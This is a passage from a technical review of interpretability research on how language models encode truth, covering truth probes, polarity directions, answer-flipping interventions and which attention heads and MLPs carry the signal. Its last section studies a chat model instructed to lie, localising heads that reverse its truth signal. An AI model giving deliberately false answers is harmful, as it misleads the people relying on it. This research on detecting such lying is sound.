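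In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, the probe is almost perfect on F0 from layer 8 and reaches nearly perfect scores on F1, F2 and F3 in the early to middle layers. Truth becomes readable much later for the arithmetic tasks and the longer counting tasks. For A1 and A2, the probe's score jumps at one layer. For A3, F4 and F5, the score stays lower and the probe's direction keeps changing from layer to layer.

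F3 behaves like a simple fact even though it mentions a count, probably because the model can check two cities one by one, as in F2. When Poulis and colleagues lengthened the list from two cities to three, the probe's AUROC fell sharply from about 1 towards the 0.75 to 0.8 of the five-city task. Adding a fourth and fifth city lowered it very little further, so the obstacle seems to be counting rather than the length of the list.

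We would expect this order if a probe can read a truth value only after the model has worked it out. Checking a fact about one city takes a lookup, whereas checking an equation requires first computing an intermediate result to compare with the stated answer. But the low scores for F4 and F5 could also arise because the model cannot count cities reliably and never arrives at a truth value. Poulis and colleagues leave the comparison with the model's own performance to future work. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) recommends making that comparison first, because activations from a task the model cannot do are easily mistaken for a complicated representation of the answer.

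### What the early peak reads

At layer 8, the F0 probes classify F0 statements well but rank the negated statements of F1 in reverse. When Poulis and colleagues applied the F0 probes to F1, the AUROC in layers 4 to 10 was close to 0, so the probes ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. From the middle layers on, the F0 probes classify negated statements well.

Levinstein and Herrmann had already shown that an earlier truth classifier failed on negated statements. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with two directions. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p, the polarity, be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for one with "not". They approximate the activation a at the end of a statement as

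a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P,

where μ is the average activation for the statement's topic and type. The vector t_G is the general, or polarity-invariant, truth direction, which points from false to true for both kinds of statement. The vector t_P is the polarity-dependent direction. It points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones.

Four statements about Paris make the meaning of t_P clearer.

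| Statement | τ | p | τp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Germany. | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Paris is not in Germany. | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The product τp is +1 whenever the sentence names the right country, whether or not it contains "not". So t_P tracks whether the city and country belong together, and t_G tracks whether the whole statement is true. The two always agree on affirmative statements, so a probe trained only on these cannot separate them. A direction for likely text would look much the same, since "Paris" and "France" also appear together in ordinary writing.

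Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions by least squares from six topics, using layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, and tested them on topics they had left out. Projecting onto t_G separates true from false statements with an AUROC close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. Along t_P, the AUROC is close to 1 for affirmative statements but close to 0 for negated ones. To look for further truth directions, they subtracted each dataset's average and then averaged its true and false statements separately. Two principal components account for more than 60 percent of the remaining variance, and their cosine similarities with t_G and t_P are 0.98 and 0.97. Adding statements with "and" or "or", or statements in German, did not produce a third large component.

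The truth subspace therefore has at least two dimensions, though Bürger and colleagues leave open whether other kinds of statement would add more dimensions. Without the subtraction and averaging, the same two components account for only about 10 percent of the variance in the activations.

The formula also predicts when an affirmative probe will invert. As in Marks and Tegmark's account of a second feature, the two parts add up in one kind of statement and oppose each other in the other: the mean difference is 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. Scored along the affirmative direction t_A = t_G + t_P, the gap between true and false negated statements is

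2(t_G − t_P) · (t_G + t_P) = 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²).

The probe classifies negated statements correctly if t_G is longer than t_P and incorrectly if t_P is longer. If the two vectors are equally long, its accuracy on negated statements is at chance.

Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance t_G and t_P each explain at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If the data are balanced and the two directions are at right angles, these shares are proportional to the directions' squared lengths. At layer 7 the share is about 0.38 for t_P and 0.09 for t_G. With those values, the formula gives a gap for negated statements that is about 60 percent as large as the gap for affirmative ones and has the wrong sign. At layer 12 both shares are about 0.33, so the gap for negated statements should vanish. By layer 16 t_G explains more than t_P, whose share is falling. The observed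 probe scores roughly match this pattern, since they are inverted up to layer 10 and good from the middle layers on. The match is not exact because the probes used logistic regression, which can tilt away from the mean difference.

Poulis and colleagues conclude from this that the two-dimensional subspace is a passing stage in the model's processing. Bürger and colleagues studied layer 12 because true and false statements are furthest apart there relative to their spread, and the two directions happen to be about equally strong at that layer. This measure of separation peaks at other layers for other tasks, so it cannot identify one best layer for truth in general.

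These figures don't show that the model has yet to compute truth in the early layers, because a direction can explain little variance and still separate true from false very well. Vicidomini found a case of this in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. At layer 14 of 28, a direction fitted to affirmative statements has an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The truth directions for affirmative and negated statements have a cosine of −0.415. If t_P and t_G are at right angles, this means that t_P dominates at this layer, with a squared length about 2.4 times that of t_G. Yet the general direction still has an AUROC of 0.954 on negated statements.

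Layer 14 is also halfway through that model, so the inversion isn't confined to early layers in every model. Vicidomini chose the layer where the probe did best on the training data, which is the usual method, but that data contained only affirmative statements, and the method led to a layer where the probe inverts. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that how a probe generalises to negation may depend more on the language model than on the type of probe. That paper counts a probe as generalising when its AUROC on negated statements exceeds 0.5. Under this rule, a probe at 0.05 and a probe at 0.5 both fail, although reversing the sign of the first would raise its AUROC to 0.95.

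### Fitting a direction to flip the answer

Yu and colleagues start from the model's behaviour. A system prompt instructs the model to answer "Yes" or "No" to a statement according to its factual accuracy, and the user's message then gives a statement about a city, a chemical element or an animal. They search for a vector v that changes the answer, by minimising the weighted sum

L = λ₁ L_add + λ₂ L_ablate + λ₃ L_retain.

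The first term, L_add, is the average of −log P(Yes) on false statements after adding v to the activations, so it is small when the addition makes the model say "Yes". The second term, L_ablate, is the average of −log(1 − P(Yes)) on true statements after removing the activations' component along v, so it is small when the removal makes the model say "No". The third, L_retain, penalises changes to the model's 30-token responses to unrelated instructions. During training the model can output only the tokens "Yes" and "No".

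Unlike a probe's loss, the loss above does not directly reward a direction for separating true statements from false ones. A vector that shifted every statement by the same amount could satisfy it without distinguishing the two, as long as adding the vector produced "Yes", removing it produced "No" and other behaviour stayed the same.

To find where such directions work best, Yu and colleagues fitted one at every layer and each of the last five token positions. They measured success as the share of truthfully answered statements whose answer became untruthful after ablation. In all the models tested, success rises sharply between 60 and 75 percent of the way through the model and falls just as sharply in the very last layers. Directions from the final token work best.

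At a well-chosen layer, a single direction flips 100 percent of the answers in both Gemma models and in the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5, and 98.6 percent in the 3B version. The paper describes training these directions with the loss, but its results table labels them as mean differences, so it is unclear how much the training contributed.

### The curves on the same models

Poulis and colleagues report that the main limits they found in Llama also hold in Gemma-2 2B and 9B. Probes transfer well among F0, F1 and F2 but poorly to the counting tasks. Two other papers give layer-by-layer figures that can be compared with the intervention results.

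Vicidomini fitted a single direction at each layer to the differences in activations between paired true and false statements, read at the full stop. Both statements in a pair end in the same full stop, so any difference there must have come from earlier in the sentence. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked the model to answer "True" or "False" and read the activations at the last token before its reply. The figures below are for their neutral prompt and a probe along t_G. The last column converts 60 to 75 percent of depth into layer numbers.

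| Model (instruction-tuned) | Layers | Where truth is readable | Where flip success rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 26 | best at layer 12 (Vicidomini) | about 16 to 20 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36 | best at layer 17 (Vicidomini) | about 22 to 27 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 42 | 54% accuracy at layer 14, 85% at layer 21 (Long and colleagues) | about 25 to 32 |

In each model, truth is readable before the intervention becomes effective. The same is probably true of other models, since readability peaks before 60 percent of depth in 13 of the 14 that Vicidomini tested. The earliest peak is at 36 percent, in Llama-3.2-3B.

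Some of the gap comes from probing at one position and looking for an effect at another. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the F0 probe is nearly perfect at the end of a bare statement by layer 8, whereas the probe that Long and colleagues placed just before the reply is only 52 percent accurate at layer 8 and 82 percent at layer 14. Information about truth reaches the end of the statement first and the answer position some layers later, as in the LLaMA-2 patching map. Part of this delay may come from differences between the statements, because the probe before the reply also had to handle negated statements and F0 contains none.

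The figures for Gemma-2 9B come closest to a fair comparison, because the probe reads the same kind of position where interventions are strongest. Probe accuracy levels off around layer 21, and flip success starts to rise sharply about four layers later. The labels still differ, because Long and colleagues trained their probes to predict the model's own verdict rather than the truth. Under the neutral prompt, however, Gemma-2 9B's verdict is correct for 98 percent of affirmative statements and 96 percent of negated ones.

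Probe results also depend on the wording of the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, the probe directions were very different from those for bare statements. On A1 and A2, the sharp jump in the probe curve became a gradual rise that peaked only in the final layers. With the question but no "Answer:" cue, the directions stayed close to those for bare statements. A model therefore seems to represent truth differently when it is about to reply than when it has only read a sentence, and the probe curve for bare statements may describe a representation that the model uses little in a yes/no task.

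Yu and colleagues fit a direction at one layer, but their ablation removes it at every layer and token position. The horizontal axis of their intervention curve therefore shows the layer where they fitted the direction, not the layer where they changed the model. This method favours directions that keep their meaning through much of the network. Poulis and colleagues report that truth probes for simple facts become similar to one another only from the middle layers on, while probes from early layers point in other directions. Suppose a model reads truth along one direction at layer 10 and another at layer 20. If the first direction were removed everywhere, the model could still rebuild the signal at layer 20 from other tokens, so its answer might not change even though it uses the first direction at layer 10.

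Early truth signals may still matter even though the early part of the curve is low. Marks and Tegmark changed the verdicts of LLaMA-2-13B by adding directions in layers 8 to 14 of 40, which is 20 to 35 percent of the way through the model.

The success of ablation also depends on where zero falls relative to the values for true and false statements, a problem Ahmad and colleagues describe for single neurons. Ablating a direction from one layer can therefore flip more answers than ablating a direction from another, even if the model relies on both equally.

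### Why flipping an answer does not locate the computation

Even with matching prompts and positions, a layer where an intervention works could be far from the layer where the model determines the truth, since later layers and positions may hold only a copy of the truth value, as in the toy model, or something computed from it. For example, a model might copy a statement's truth value to the last token in layer 16 and convert it into a preference for "Yes" or "No" in layer 20. An experimenter could flip the answer by changing the last token after layer 17 or after layer 21, but after layer 21 the direction would represent the reply rather than the statement's truth.

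The yes/no experiments can't show whether v represents truth or agreement. The intervention counts as a success when the model stops answering "Yes" to a true statement, which would also happen if v represented agreement. Yu and colleagues tried other answer words, including "true" and "false", and saw no significant difference. When they let the model use its full vocabulary, it sometimes replied "Sí" or "Nein" after the intervention. The direction is therefore not tied to one English word, but it could still represent a general tendency to affirm or deny. Asking whether the statement is false would help distinguish the two, because the correct reply to a true statement is then "No". Removing v should change that "No" to "Yes" if v represents truth, but not if it represents agreement.

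Another difficulty is that many different directions can flip the answer. Yu and colleagues searched for sets of up to five perpendicular vectors that all satisfy their loss. They then tested 64 random mixtures from each set's "concept cone", which contains every mixture of the vectors with non-negative weights. In Gemma-2 9B, mixtures of five vectors still flipped 97.3 percent of answers on average. In Gemma-2 2B, the rate was 100 percent for two vectors but 27.1 percent for five. Side effects were small in both models, with an average KL divergence (a measure of how far the output probabilities move) of 0.031 and 0.045 on unrelated instructions, below the cut-off of 0.1.

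Yu and colleagues suggest that the vectors may correspond to different aspects of factual reasoning, such as certainty or subject area, though they haven't found an interpretation for any of them. In Gemma-2 9B, only the first vector overlaps with the mean-difference direction, with a cosine between 0.12 and 0.23, and they take this as evidence that the mean difference captures only one facet of truth. But the cosines for the other vectors are around 10⁻⁸, and two unrelated directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.017. Values this close to zero probably come from a constraint in the search, so they are weak evidence about the model.

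A search that rewards only the effect on the output may also find routes that the model rarely or never uses on its own, as Liu and Chen found when they planted dormant pathways. The cones show that several directions can easily change the answer in the larger models, but not that the model stores truth along all of them.

The change between the two truth directions is a better clue to where the model computes truth than the flip rate is. Whether "Paris is not in Germany" is true depends on whether the city matches the country and on the word "not", and the model has to combine the two. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the direction that ignores "not" dominates at layer 7, and the general truth direction has overtaken it by layer 16. We would see this pattern if the model combined the match with the negation in those layers. They also come before layers 19 to 24, which are at 60 to 75 percent of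 this model's depth. But the measurements cover only the last token, and attention may have copied the finished result there from an earlier token. To settle this, we would need to test separately what each layer's attention heads and MLP add to the residual stream.

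## Which components write the truth signal

Only attention heads and MLPs add anything to the residual stream, so some of them must write the truth value there. The model's answer doesn't reliably show which ones, because it also depends on components that only turn a stored truth value into a reply. Some researchers therefore patch or ablate a component and measure the effect on a truth probe's output, either instead of the model's answer or alongside it.

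### The probe's output as the target

The experimenter trains a probe at one layer and position and then freezes it. If p is the probe's output and M measures the model's answer, removing a component c has two effects:

Δ_probe(c) = p(without c) − p(intact)

Δ_answer(c) = M(without c) − M(intact)

Repeating this for every component gives two maps of the same model.

The maps can differ even in the first toy model, where layer 2 writes the truth value into x1, layer 3 copies it into x2, and the answer depends on x2. For a probe that reads x1 after layer 4, removing layer 2's output ruins both the probe and the answer, but removing layer 3's output ruins only the answer. If layer 4 wrote another copy into a third coordinate that nothing else reads, removing layer 4's output would ruin a probe on that coordinate but not the answer.

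Some differences come from the probe. It may detect a feature that only correlates with truth, in which case its map shows which components produce that feature. An ablation can also raise the probe's scores for true and false statements equally, which changes its average output without making the two harder to tell apart. The ablation can also rotate the truth direction, so that the frozen probe fails even though a newly trained one would succeed.

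Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, tested what evidence a probe relies on when it predicts whether a model's own answer is wrong. The probe reads the activations at the answer's key words. In 12 models, they stopped all later positions from attending to the question's key words, such as "capital" and "South Carolina". They then sorted the answers into two groups by whether the probe's prediction flipped.

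The groups necessarily differ on the test used to sort them, but they also differed on a separate one. When Luo and colleagues removed the question and ran the model on the answer alone, the probe's output changed substantially in the group that had flipped and hardly at all in the other. The answers in the flipped group were more often correct and tended to concern better-known subjects. For obscure subjects, the probe seems to rely on the answer's own text. An answer such as "Columbia" is neither right nor wrong without a question, so the probe is very unlikely to be reading a truth value that the model worked out in these cases. A component could therefore strongly affect this probe's output without helping the model judge truth.

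Single heads show the same mismatch. *COMPASS* (2026), which presents a method for steering models towards correct reasoning, starts from the observation that properties such as truthfulness can be read from several attention heads. It finds that only a few heads change the generated answer when intervened on.

### A probe for whether the model knows the answer

In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) made both maps for eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. Their probe predicts whether the model will answer a question correctly, which is not quite the same as whether a statement is true. They sampled 32 answers to each question and trained the probe to predict the share that were correct, using the last layer's activations at the end of the question, before the model has answered. An output of 0.47 should mean the model gets the question right 47 percent of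 the time.

For the patching experiment, they replaced the embeddings of the question's subject with zeros, for example those of "Abdullah Ahmad Badawi" in a question about his religion. They then restored the original activation at one place at a time. At each place they recorded the probability m of the correct first token and the probe's output p. If the answer and the probe depend on the same places, a restoration that brings m halfway back should also bring p halfway back:

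(m_restored − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted) = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted).

One side of the equation is the restoration's NIE for the answer, and the other is its NIE for the probe. The equation predicted m well, with an R² (the share of the variation it explains) above 0.6 in most cases. On 403 of 414 questions, the fit was significantly better than when Teplica and colleagues shuffled the places at random. The places that mattered clustered at the subject's tokens in early layers and at the last token in later layers.

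The two maps also differed in places. Information about the answer and about confidence often reached the last token in different layers, so different heads may carry them, though Teplica and colleagues did not test single heads. For "What is the owner of Google Street View?", restoring the word "Google" made the model less likely to answer "Google" but raised the probe's confidence. The same happened with many questions that contain their answer.

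Teplica and colleagues left out questions where the model gave the correct answer a probability of 5 percent or less. This removes the cases where the model is confidently wrong, which would be the most informative because a probe for correctness should then disagree with the model's answer. The probe was also confident in some of the excluded cases, and they suggest that it was following the model's preferred wrong answer. This would not be surprising for a probe on the last layer, because the model converts that layer's activations directly into token scores.

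In a second experiment, they set the output of one whole attention layer or MLP to zero and compared the loss of accuracy with the size of the change in the probe's output. The two were related more closely than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, but the median R² was only 0.33. It ranged from 0.93 for Llama 3 8B on one set of trivia questions to −0.81 for Llama 2 13B Chat on another set. A negative value means the prediction is worse than using the average. Because removing a single layer often does little harm, they also removed random sets of components, about a fifth at a time, and used regression to estimate each component's effect on the answer and on the probe. The two sets of estimates were again related, with R² between 0.06 and 0.53.

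Some of this agreement may only reflect general damage. Teplica and colleagues point out that zeroing an early or late MLP can leave a model unable to write coherent text, which would affect both measures. For Llama 2 13B on one set of science questions, the probe's average output tracks the model's accuracy across ablations with an R² of 0.84, even though the probe's balanced accuracy is 50.1 percent, no better than giving the same verdict on every question. An average can follow the model's overall state even when the probe gives little information about individual questions.

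For recalled facts, the answer and the probe depend largely on the same layers and token positions, and the patching results are the better evidence for this. This makes it less likely that a separate part of the model judges its knowledge afterwards. But the answer and the confidence could still come from different heads, since a single layer contains dozens of them.

### What attention and the MLP each add

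Each layer adds an attention output and an MLP output to the residual stream. Vicidomini recorded both outputs at the full stop for 250 pairs of true and false statements in 14 models, all under 4 billion parameters, and fitted a truth direction to each output. At the layer where truth is most readable from the residual stream, the attention output had a higher AUROC than the MLP output in every model. The values were 0.895 for attention and 0.815 for the MLP in Gemma-2 2B, and 0.868 and 0.848 in Qwen2.5 3B. The gap exceeded 0.03, the paper's threshold for a real difference, in ten of the 14 models.

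Attention's lead does not show that attention computes truth. Attention is the only route by which a difference between the two statements can reach the full stop, and a head may just relay what an MLP computed at an earlier word. Vicidomini calls the idea that attention carries the signal "not yet causal" in one place, but says in another that attention builds it "causally". The paper's ablations all start one layer after the peak, so they can't show what built the signal before it. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Value Vectors in LLMs* (2025) also reports truth-related patterns in some of the vectors that MLPs combine to form their output. That evidence is correlational too, but it is a reason not to credit attention alone.

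Vicidomini's second claim is that the MLP opposes the truth signal. To test it, Vicidomini projected the attention output a and the MLP output f onto the truth direction and compared the averages for true and false statements. The result depended on how the direction was fitted. With a direction fitted to h + a + f, the MLP seemed to push towards truth at the peak and against it one layer later in 13 of the 14 models. But that direction is biased towards f, because f is part of the sum. With a direction fitted to h + a, the MLP already pushed against truth at the peak. In one middle layer of Llama-3.2 3B, the gap between true and false statements was −1.43 standard deviations for the MLP and +1.63 for attention.

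The positive figure for attention has the same flaw, since h + a contains a. Vicidomini also used directions fitted to earlier layers, where neither contribution is present yet, and still found a positive figure for attention and a negative one for the MLP in nearly all cases. The main exception was a 3-billion-parameter Granite model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs.

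These projections describe what the MLP adds but not what effect this has. Vicidomini therefore removed either all the MLP outputs or all the attention outputs from the three layers after the peak, and fitted a new truth direction at the end. The table gives the intact model's AUROC for five of the nine models tested, and the change after each removal.

| Model | Before the three layers | After them, intact | Change with MLPs removed | Change with attention removed |
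|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.831 | 0.793 | +0.053 | −0.055 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.691 | 0.551 | +0.193 | −0.020 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.785 | 0.740 | +0.107 | −0.147 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.748 | 0.574 | +0.211 | −0.038 |
| Granite 3B | 0.682 | 0.570 | +0.131 | +0.011 |

Removing the MLPs raised the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.21 in all nine models, which is good evidence that MLPs after the peak make truth harder to read at the full stop. The evidence that attention preserves the signal is weaker. Removing attention lowered the AUROC in eight models, but in several of them by no more than about 0.02, roughly the sampling error.

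A gentler intervention supports the result for MLPs. In most of these models, an MLP multiplies two sets of numbers, a gate that sets how much passes through and a value that sets what passes. Vicidomini left the MLP running but replaced the value with its average over the two statements of a pair, which removes only what differs between them. Readability rose by 0.064 to 0.123 in all seven models tested. MLPs therefore lower readability at least partly through output that depends on which of the two statements the model has read, not just through unrelated output that obscures the signal.

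But direct opposition explains only a small part of the decline. When Vicidomini removed only the part of one MLP's output that lies along the truth direction, readability rose in 17 of 18 tests, by 0.014 on average. Removing a random direction had almost no effect. By comparison, TinyLlama's AUROC falls by 0.174 over the three layers after the peak.

In three of six models, removing the part of the MLP's output at right angles to the truth direction lowered readability in later layers by 0.02 to 0.03. This part cannot change the truth score in its own layer, so later layers must turn some of it back into a truth signal. The MLP therefore also helps later layers represent truth, so it does more than oppose the signal. All these tests measure readability, not whether the model's answers change.

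### Recall and contrast in a one-layer model

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) examines how a component could detect a false statement, using a transformer small enough to analyze, with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. Each training sequence has four tokens, such as "France, Paris, Italy, Rome": a subject x, an attribute y, a second subject x′ and a second attribute y′. In a share ρ of the sequences both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random. A wrong y means that y′ will be random too, so detecting the error helps the model predict y′. If there are very many possible attributes, the gain is 1 bit per prediction at ρ = 0.5 and about 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99.

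For this to happen in real training, false statements have to cluster in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues cite a collection of 2,913 news articles in which annotators marked 2.1 percent of the events as certainly false. Two such events occur in the same article about twice as often as they would by chance. This is weak evidence that false statements cluster, because the label marks events that an article says did not happen, and an accurate article can contain many of those.

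The mechanism is easiest to follow in a version where every token has its own coordinates and the head gives equal weight to all tokens so far. Let e stand for a token as an input, u for a token as a possible prediction, and g(x) for the correct attribute of x. The trained head does the following:

1. For the subject, it recalls the stored attribute and subtracts the subject: −α₁ e(x) + β₁ u(g(x)).
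2. For the stated attribute, it subtracts that attribute and adds the subject to which it belongs: α₂ e(g⁻¹(y)) − β₂ u(y).
3. It averages the two results and adds the average to the residual stream.
4. Normalization then divides the whole vector by its length.

For "France, Paris", the recalled Paris cancels the stated Paris, and the two copies of France cancel each other. For "France, Rome", nothing cancels, so the head adds Paris − Rome + Italy − France. The vector is therefore longer after a false statement.

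A linear probe cannot detect length alone. Before normalization, the stream is the sum of one part that depends on x and one that depends on y. Under any linear probe, the scores for "France, Paris" and "Italy, Rome" therefore have the same total as the scores for "France, Rome" and "Italy, Paris", so no threshold can put both true pairs above both false ones.

Normalization changes this. Suppose that all four coefficients are 1, and that the stream at y also contains the token's own embedding and a position vector, each of length 1. After a true statement the stream has length √2, so dividing by the length reduces the position entry from 1 to 0.71. After a false statement the length is √3 and the entry becomes 0.58. A probe can now separate true from false using the position entry, which did not depend on truth before normalization. The model also uses this difference, because the smaller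 length after a true statement leaves larger logits, so the model predicts y′ with more confidence.

Ravfogel and colleagues also trained the model with all its parts free to change, at ρ = 0.99. The model memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches, but truth became linearly readable only after about 7,500, when the model also became less confident after false statements. As in the simple version, truth was readable from the activations after normalisation but not from those before it.

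Truth can appear in different places in different training runs. In four of five three-layer runs, the model computed truth at y and copied it to x′ in the next layer. One-layer models have no later layer to do the copying, and in them truth was readable mainly at x′.

### What carries over to real language models

Small transformers with MLPs, trained on paired factual sentences, went through the same two phases. In Llama 3 8B, the correct word to complete a factual prompt was about 4.6 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the mean-difference direction at layer 11 made the correct word more likely again. These results fit the theory, but false context would also affect a model that just continues a pattern of wrong answers. The steering result shows that later layers respond to the direction, but it doesn't show how earlier layers produced it.

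Ravfogel and colleagues also followed Pythia-6.9B through its training. By step 5,000 it completed 44 percent of the facts correctly, and a probe for whether the context was true had an AUROC of 0.65. By the end of training these figures were 88 percent and 0.83. Memorization developed earlier than truth encoding, but the two overlapped and there was no sudden jump. They found no evidence that normalization creates the linear signal in this model, where truth becomes readable gradually over many layers. Large models could still compare a recalled fact with the stated one, but it is unconfirmed that normalization makes truth readable in them as it does in the small model. Llama models also normalize only the copy of the stream that each component reads, so a signal created there would reach the stream itself only if that component wrote it back.

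Real models make a different kind of comparison when they check arithmetic. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small models short solutions, some with an error such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", and measured the models' own verdicts of valid or invalid rather than a probe's output. Using gradient estimates, they found that less than 0.1 percent of the connections between components were enough to reproduce the verdicts. Many of these connections run through "consistency heads" in the lower to middle layers, which check whether the numbers in the solution match. Patching a small set of these heads was enough to control the verdict.

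The models mostly compute the sum in later layers, after this check. On this account, a model can reject "16 apples" because it conflicts with the 13 earlier in the text, without having worked out 5 + 8. An error should be harder to catch if the solution has the same wrong number in both places. When Bertolazzi and colleagues added activations from later layers to earlier ones, the models detected errors much better, which suggests that the check normally runs without the computed result.

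For simple facts, none of these studies traces the truth value to the heads or MLPs that first produce it. Based on the argument about additive scores, one could look for them using the four statements that combine Paris and Berlin with France and Germany. For each component, one would add its outputs on the two true statements and subtract its outputs on the two false ones. The result is zero if the component only passes on the city and the country separately. The earliest components with a consistently nonzero result along the truth direction would be candidates for where the model compares the city with the country.

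### What a falling probe curve may mean

A truth value stays in the residual stream unless a later layer changes it. If a probe stops working at a later layer, the model may have erased the value, rotated it into another direction or moved it to another position. Further probes can help distinguish these cases.

| What happened | Old probe, same position | New probe, same position | New probe, later position |
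|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated | fails | works | may work or fail |
| Moved | fails | fails | works |
| Erased | fails | fails | fails |

A standard probe curve uses a new probe at every layer, so rotation of the truth direction between layers cannot by itself make the curve fall. It can still ruin a detector that applies one fixed direction at every layer. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) follows correct and incorrect continuations of the same query through every layer, measuring both probe accuracy and how the activations shift.

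Vicidomini's results show some rotation of the truth direction and some real loss of signal. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the AUROC three layers after the peak is 0.712. Removing the MLPs raises it to 0.757 along the direction fitted to the intact model and to 0.815 along a newly fitted one, so more than half of the recovered signal lies outside the original direction. Rotation can't be the whole explanation, because the AUROC falls after the peak in the intact model even when a new direction is fitted at each layer. Vicidomini fitted only one direction at a time, and some of the missing signal may be spread over several. An ordinary linear probe, which can combine several directions, did better than the single direction at the peak.

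Moving the value to a later token is unlikely to explain this decline, because the statements end at the full stop and no token follows it. That explanation is more plausible in the LLaMA-2 patching experiment, where the verdict comes several tokens after the statement. Even there, copying the value would lower the curve at the full stop only if something also overwrote the original. A value that no linear probe detects may still be present in a nonlinear form.

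## Instructed lying and sycophancy: heads that override a truth signal

A truth probe's outputs may become inverted in later layers, for example when a model follows an instruction to lie. In a 2023 experiment on LLaMA-2, probing and patching both identified the same few layers as the source of this change, which makes the experiment a good case for studying what such layers do.

### Telling LLaMA-2 to lie

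Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, gave LLaMA-2-70b-chat a system prompt telling it either to be honest or to lie, then asked it whether simple statements were true or false. They kept only statements that the smaller LLaMA-2-7b-chat had answered correctly with more than 85 percent probability, so wrong answers were unlikely to come from ignorance.

Campbell and colleagues needed the model to lie in a single token. When lying about a false statement, however, it tended to produce filler such as "That's simple!" before the word "true", so its next-token probabilities leaned towards "False". They fixed this by writing the start of the reply themselves, for example "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely". With the best prompts, the model was right more than 95 percent of the time when told to be honest and less than 5 percent of the time when told to lie.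 The model must have information about which statements are true, because otherwise it could not be wrong about nearly all of them.

They trained a probe on each attention head's output at the last token, once under the honest prompt and once under the lying prompt, and tested each probe under the other prompt. In the early-middle layers, many probes transfer with up to about 90 percent accuracy. After about layer 23 of 80, many are only about 10 percent accurate, and the probes' weight vectors for the two prompts point in nearly opposite directions.

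Campbell and colleagues copied the heads' outputs from the honest run into the lying run on the same statement, patching five layers at a time at the last 25 tokens. Patching layers 19 to 23 raised the lying model's accuracy from 2 to 63 percent. To find the heads responsible, they repeated the patch on 50 science statements, leaving out a different one of the 320 heads in these layers each time. Omitting the head lowered accuracy for only 46 of them. On the full set of science statements, patching just these 46 gave 83 percent accuracy, compared with 64 percent for all 320. Some of the other heads may push the model away from the honest answer, or patching so many heads may add noise.

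Patching the 46 heads also works on other topics and prompts, but not equally well. With the original prompts, the patched model's accuracy was 72 percent on statements about companies but only 40 percent on inventions, where the honest model scores 81 percent. With a different lying prompt and a different opening for the reply, the patched model came within five percentage points of the honest one on all six topics. With a system prompt that was only an instruction to answer "in an inaccurate manner", the patched model reached 44 percent on the science statements.

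Probing and patching agree less well on the token position. The probes detect the reversal at the last token, but patching the 46 heads there alone raised accuracy on the science statements only from 4.4 to 8.8 percent. Patching them at the last five tokens raised it to 35 percent, and at the last 15 to 70 percent. Undoing the reversal requires changes at many earlier tokens, probably because later layers can still get the instruction to lie from them.

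### Why patching finds the reversal and not the computation

Both runs contain the same statement, so its truth value doesn't change. If the model computes this value in layer 15, copying layer 15 from the honest run replaces the value with an identical one, and the model still lies. As in the LLaMA-2 patching map, patching can reveal only components that handle what differs between the two runs, which here is the instruction.

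Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be +1 for an instruction to be honest and −1 for an instruction to lie. The model should answer TRUE when the product st is +1. The table shows the result each test would give at a place in the model that holds one of these values, if the answer depends on that place.

| Value at the place | Honest-trained probe, tested on the lying run | Patch from the honest run, same statement | Patch from a statement of opposite truth, same instruction |
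|---|---|---|---|
| t (truth) | works | no change | answer flips |
| s (instruction) | at chance | answer flips | no change |
| st (answer to give) | inverted | answer flips | answer flips |

The probe results fit the first row before layer 19 and the third row after layer 23. Somewhere between those layers, the model combines the truth value with the instruction, which needs a nonlinear step, as in the earlier example with a city's real and stated country. But the truth value was already available by then, and the experiment doesn't show which earlier components produced it.

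The patching result doesn't show whether the 46 heads write only the instruction (s), leaving later components to reverse the truth value, or write the reversed value themselves (st). Copying their outputs from an honest run on one statement into a lying run on another could distinguish the two. Suppose the lying model is judging a false statement and the copied outputs come from a true one. If the heads write s, the model should become honest and answer FALSE. If they write st, it should give the other statement's answer, TRUE.

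It is also unclear whether st counts as a truth value. In an honest run it equals t, so a probe trained only on honest runs can't distinguish "this statement is true" from "the answer will be TRUE". Campbell and colleagues leave open whether the reversed signal represents truth, an intention or the coming answer word. But they found that attention layers before layer 40 add almost nothing directly to the logit difference between the two answers, so the signal at layer 23 isn't yet a preference for one output word.

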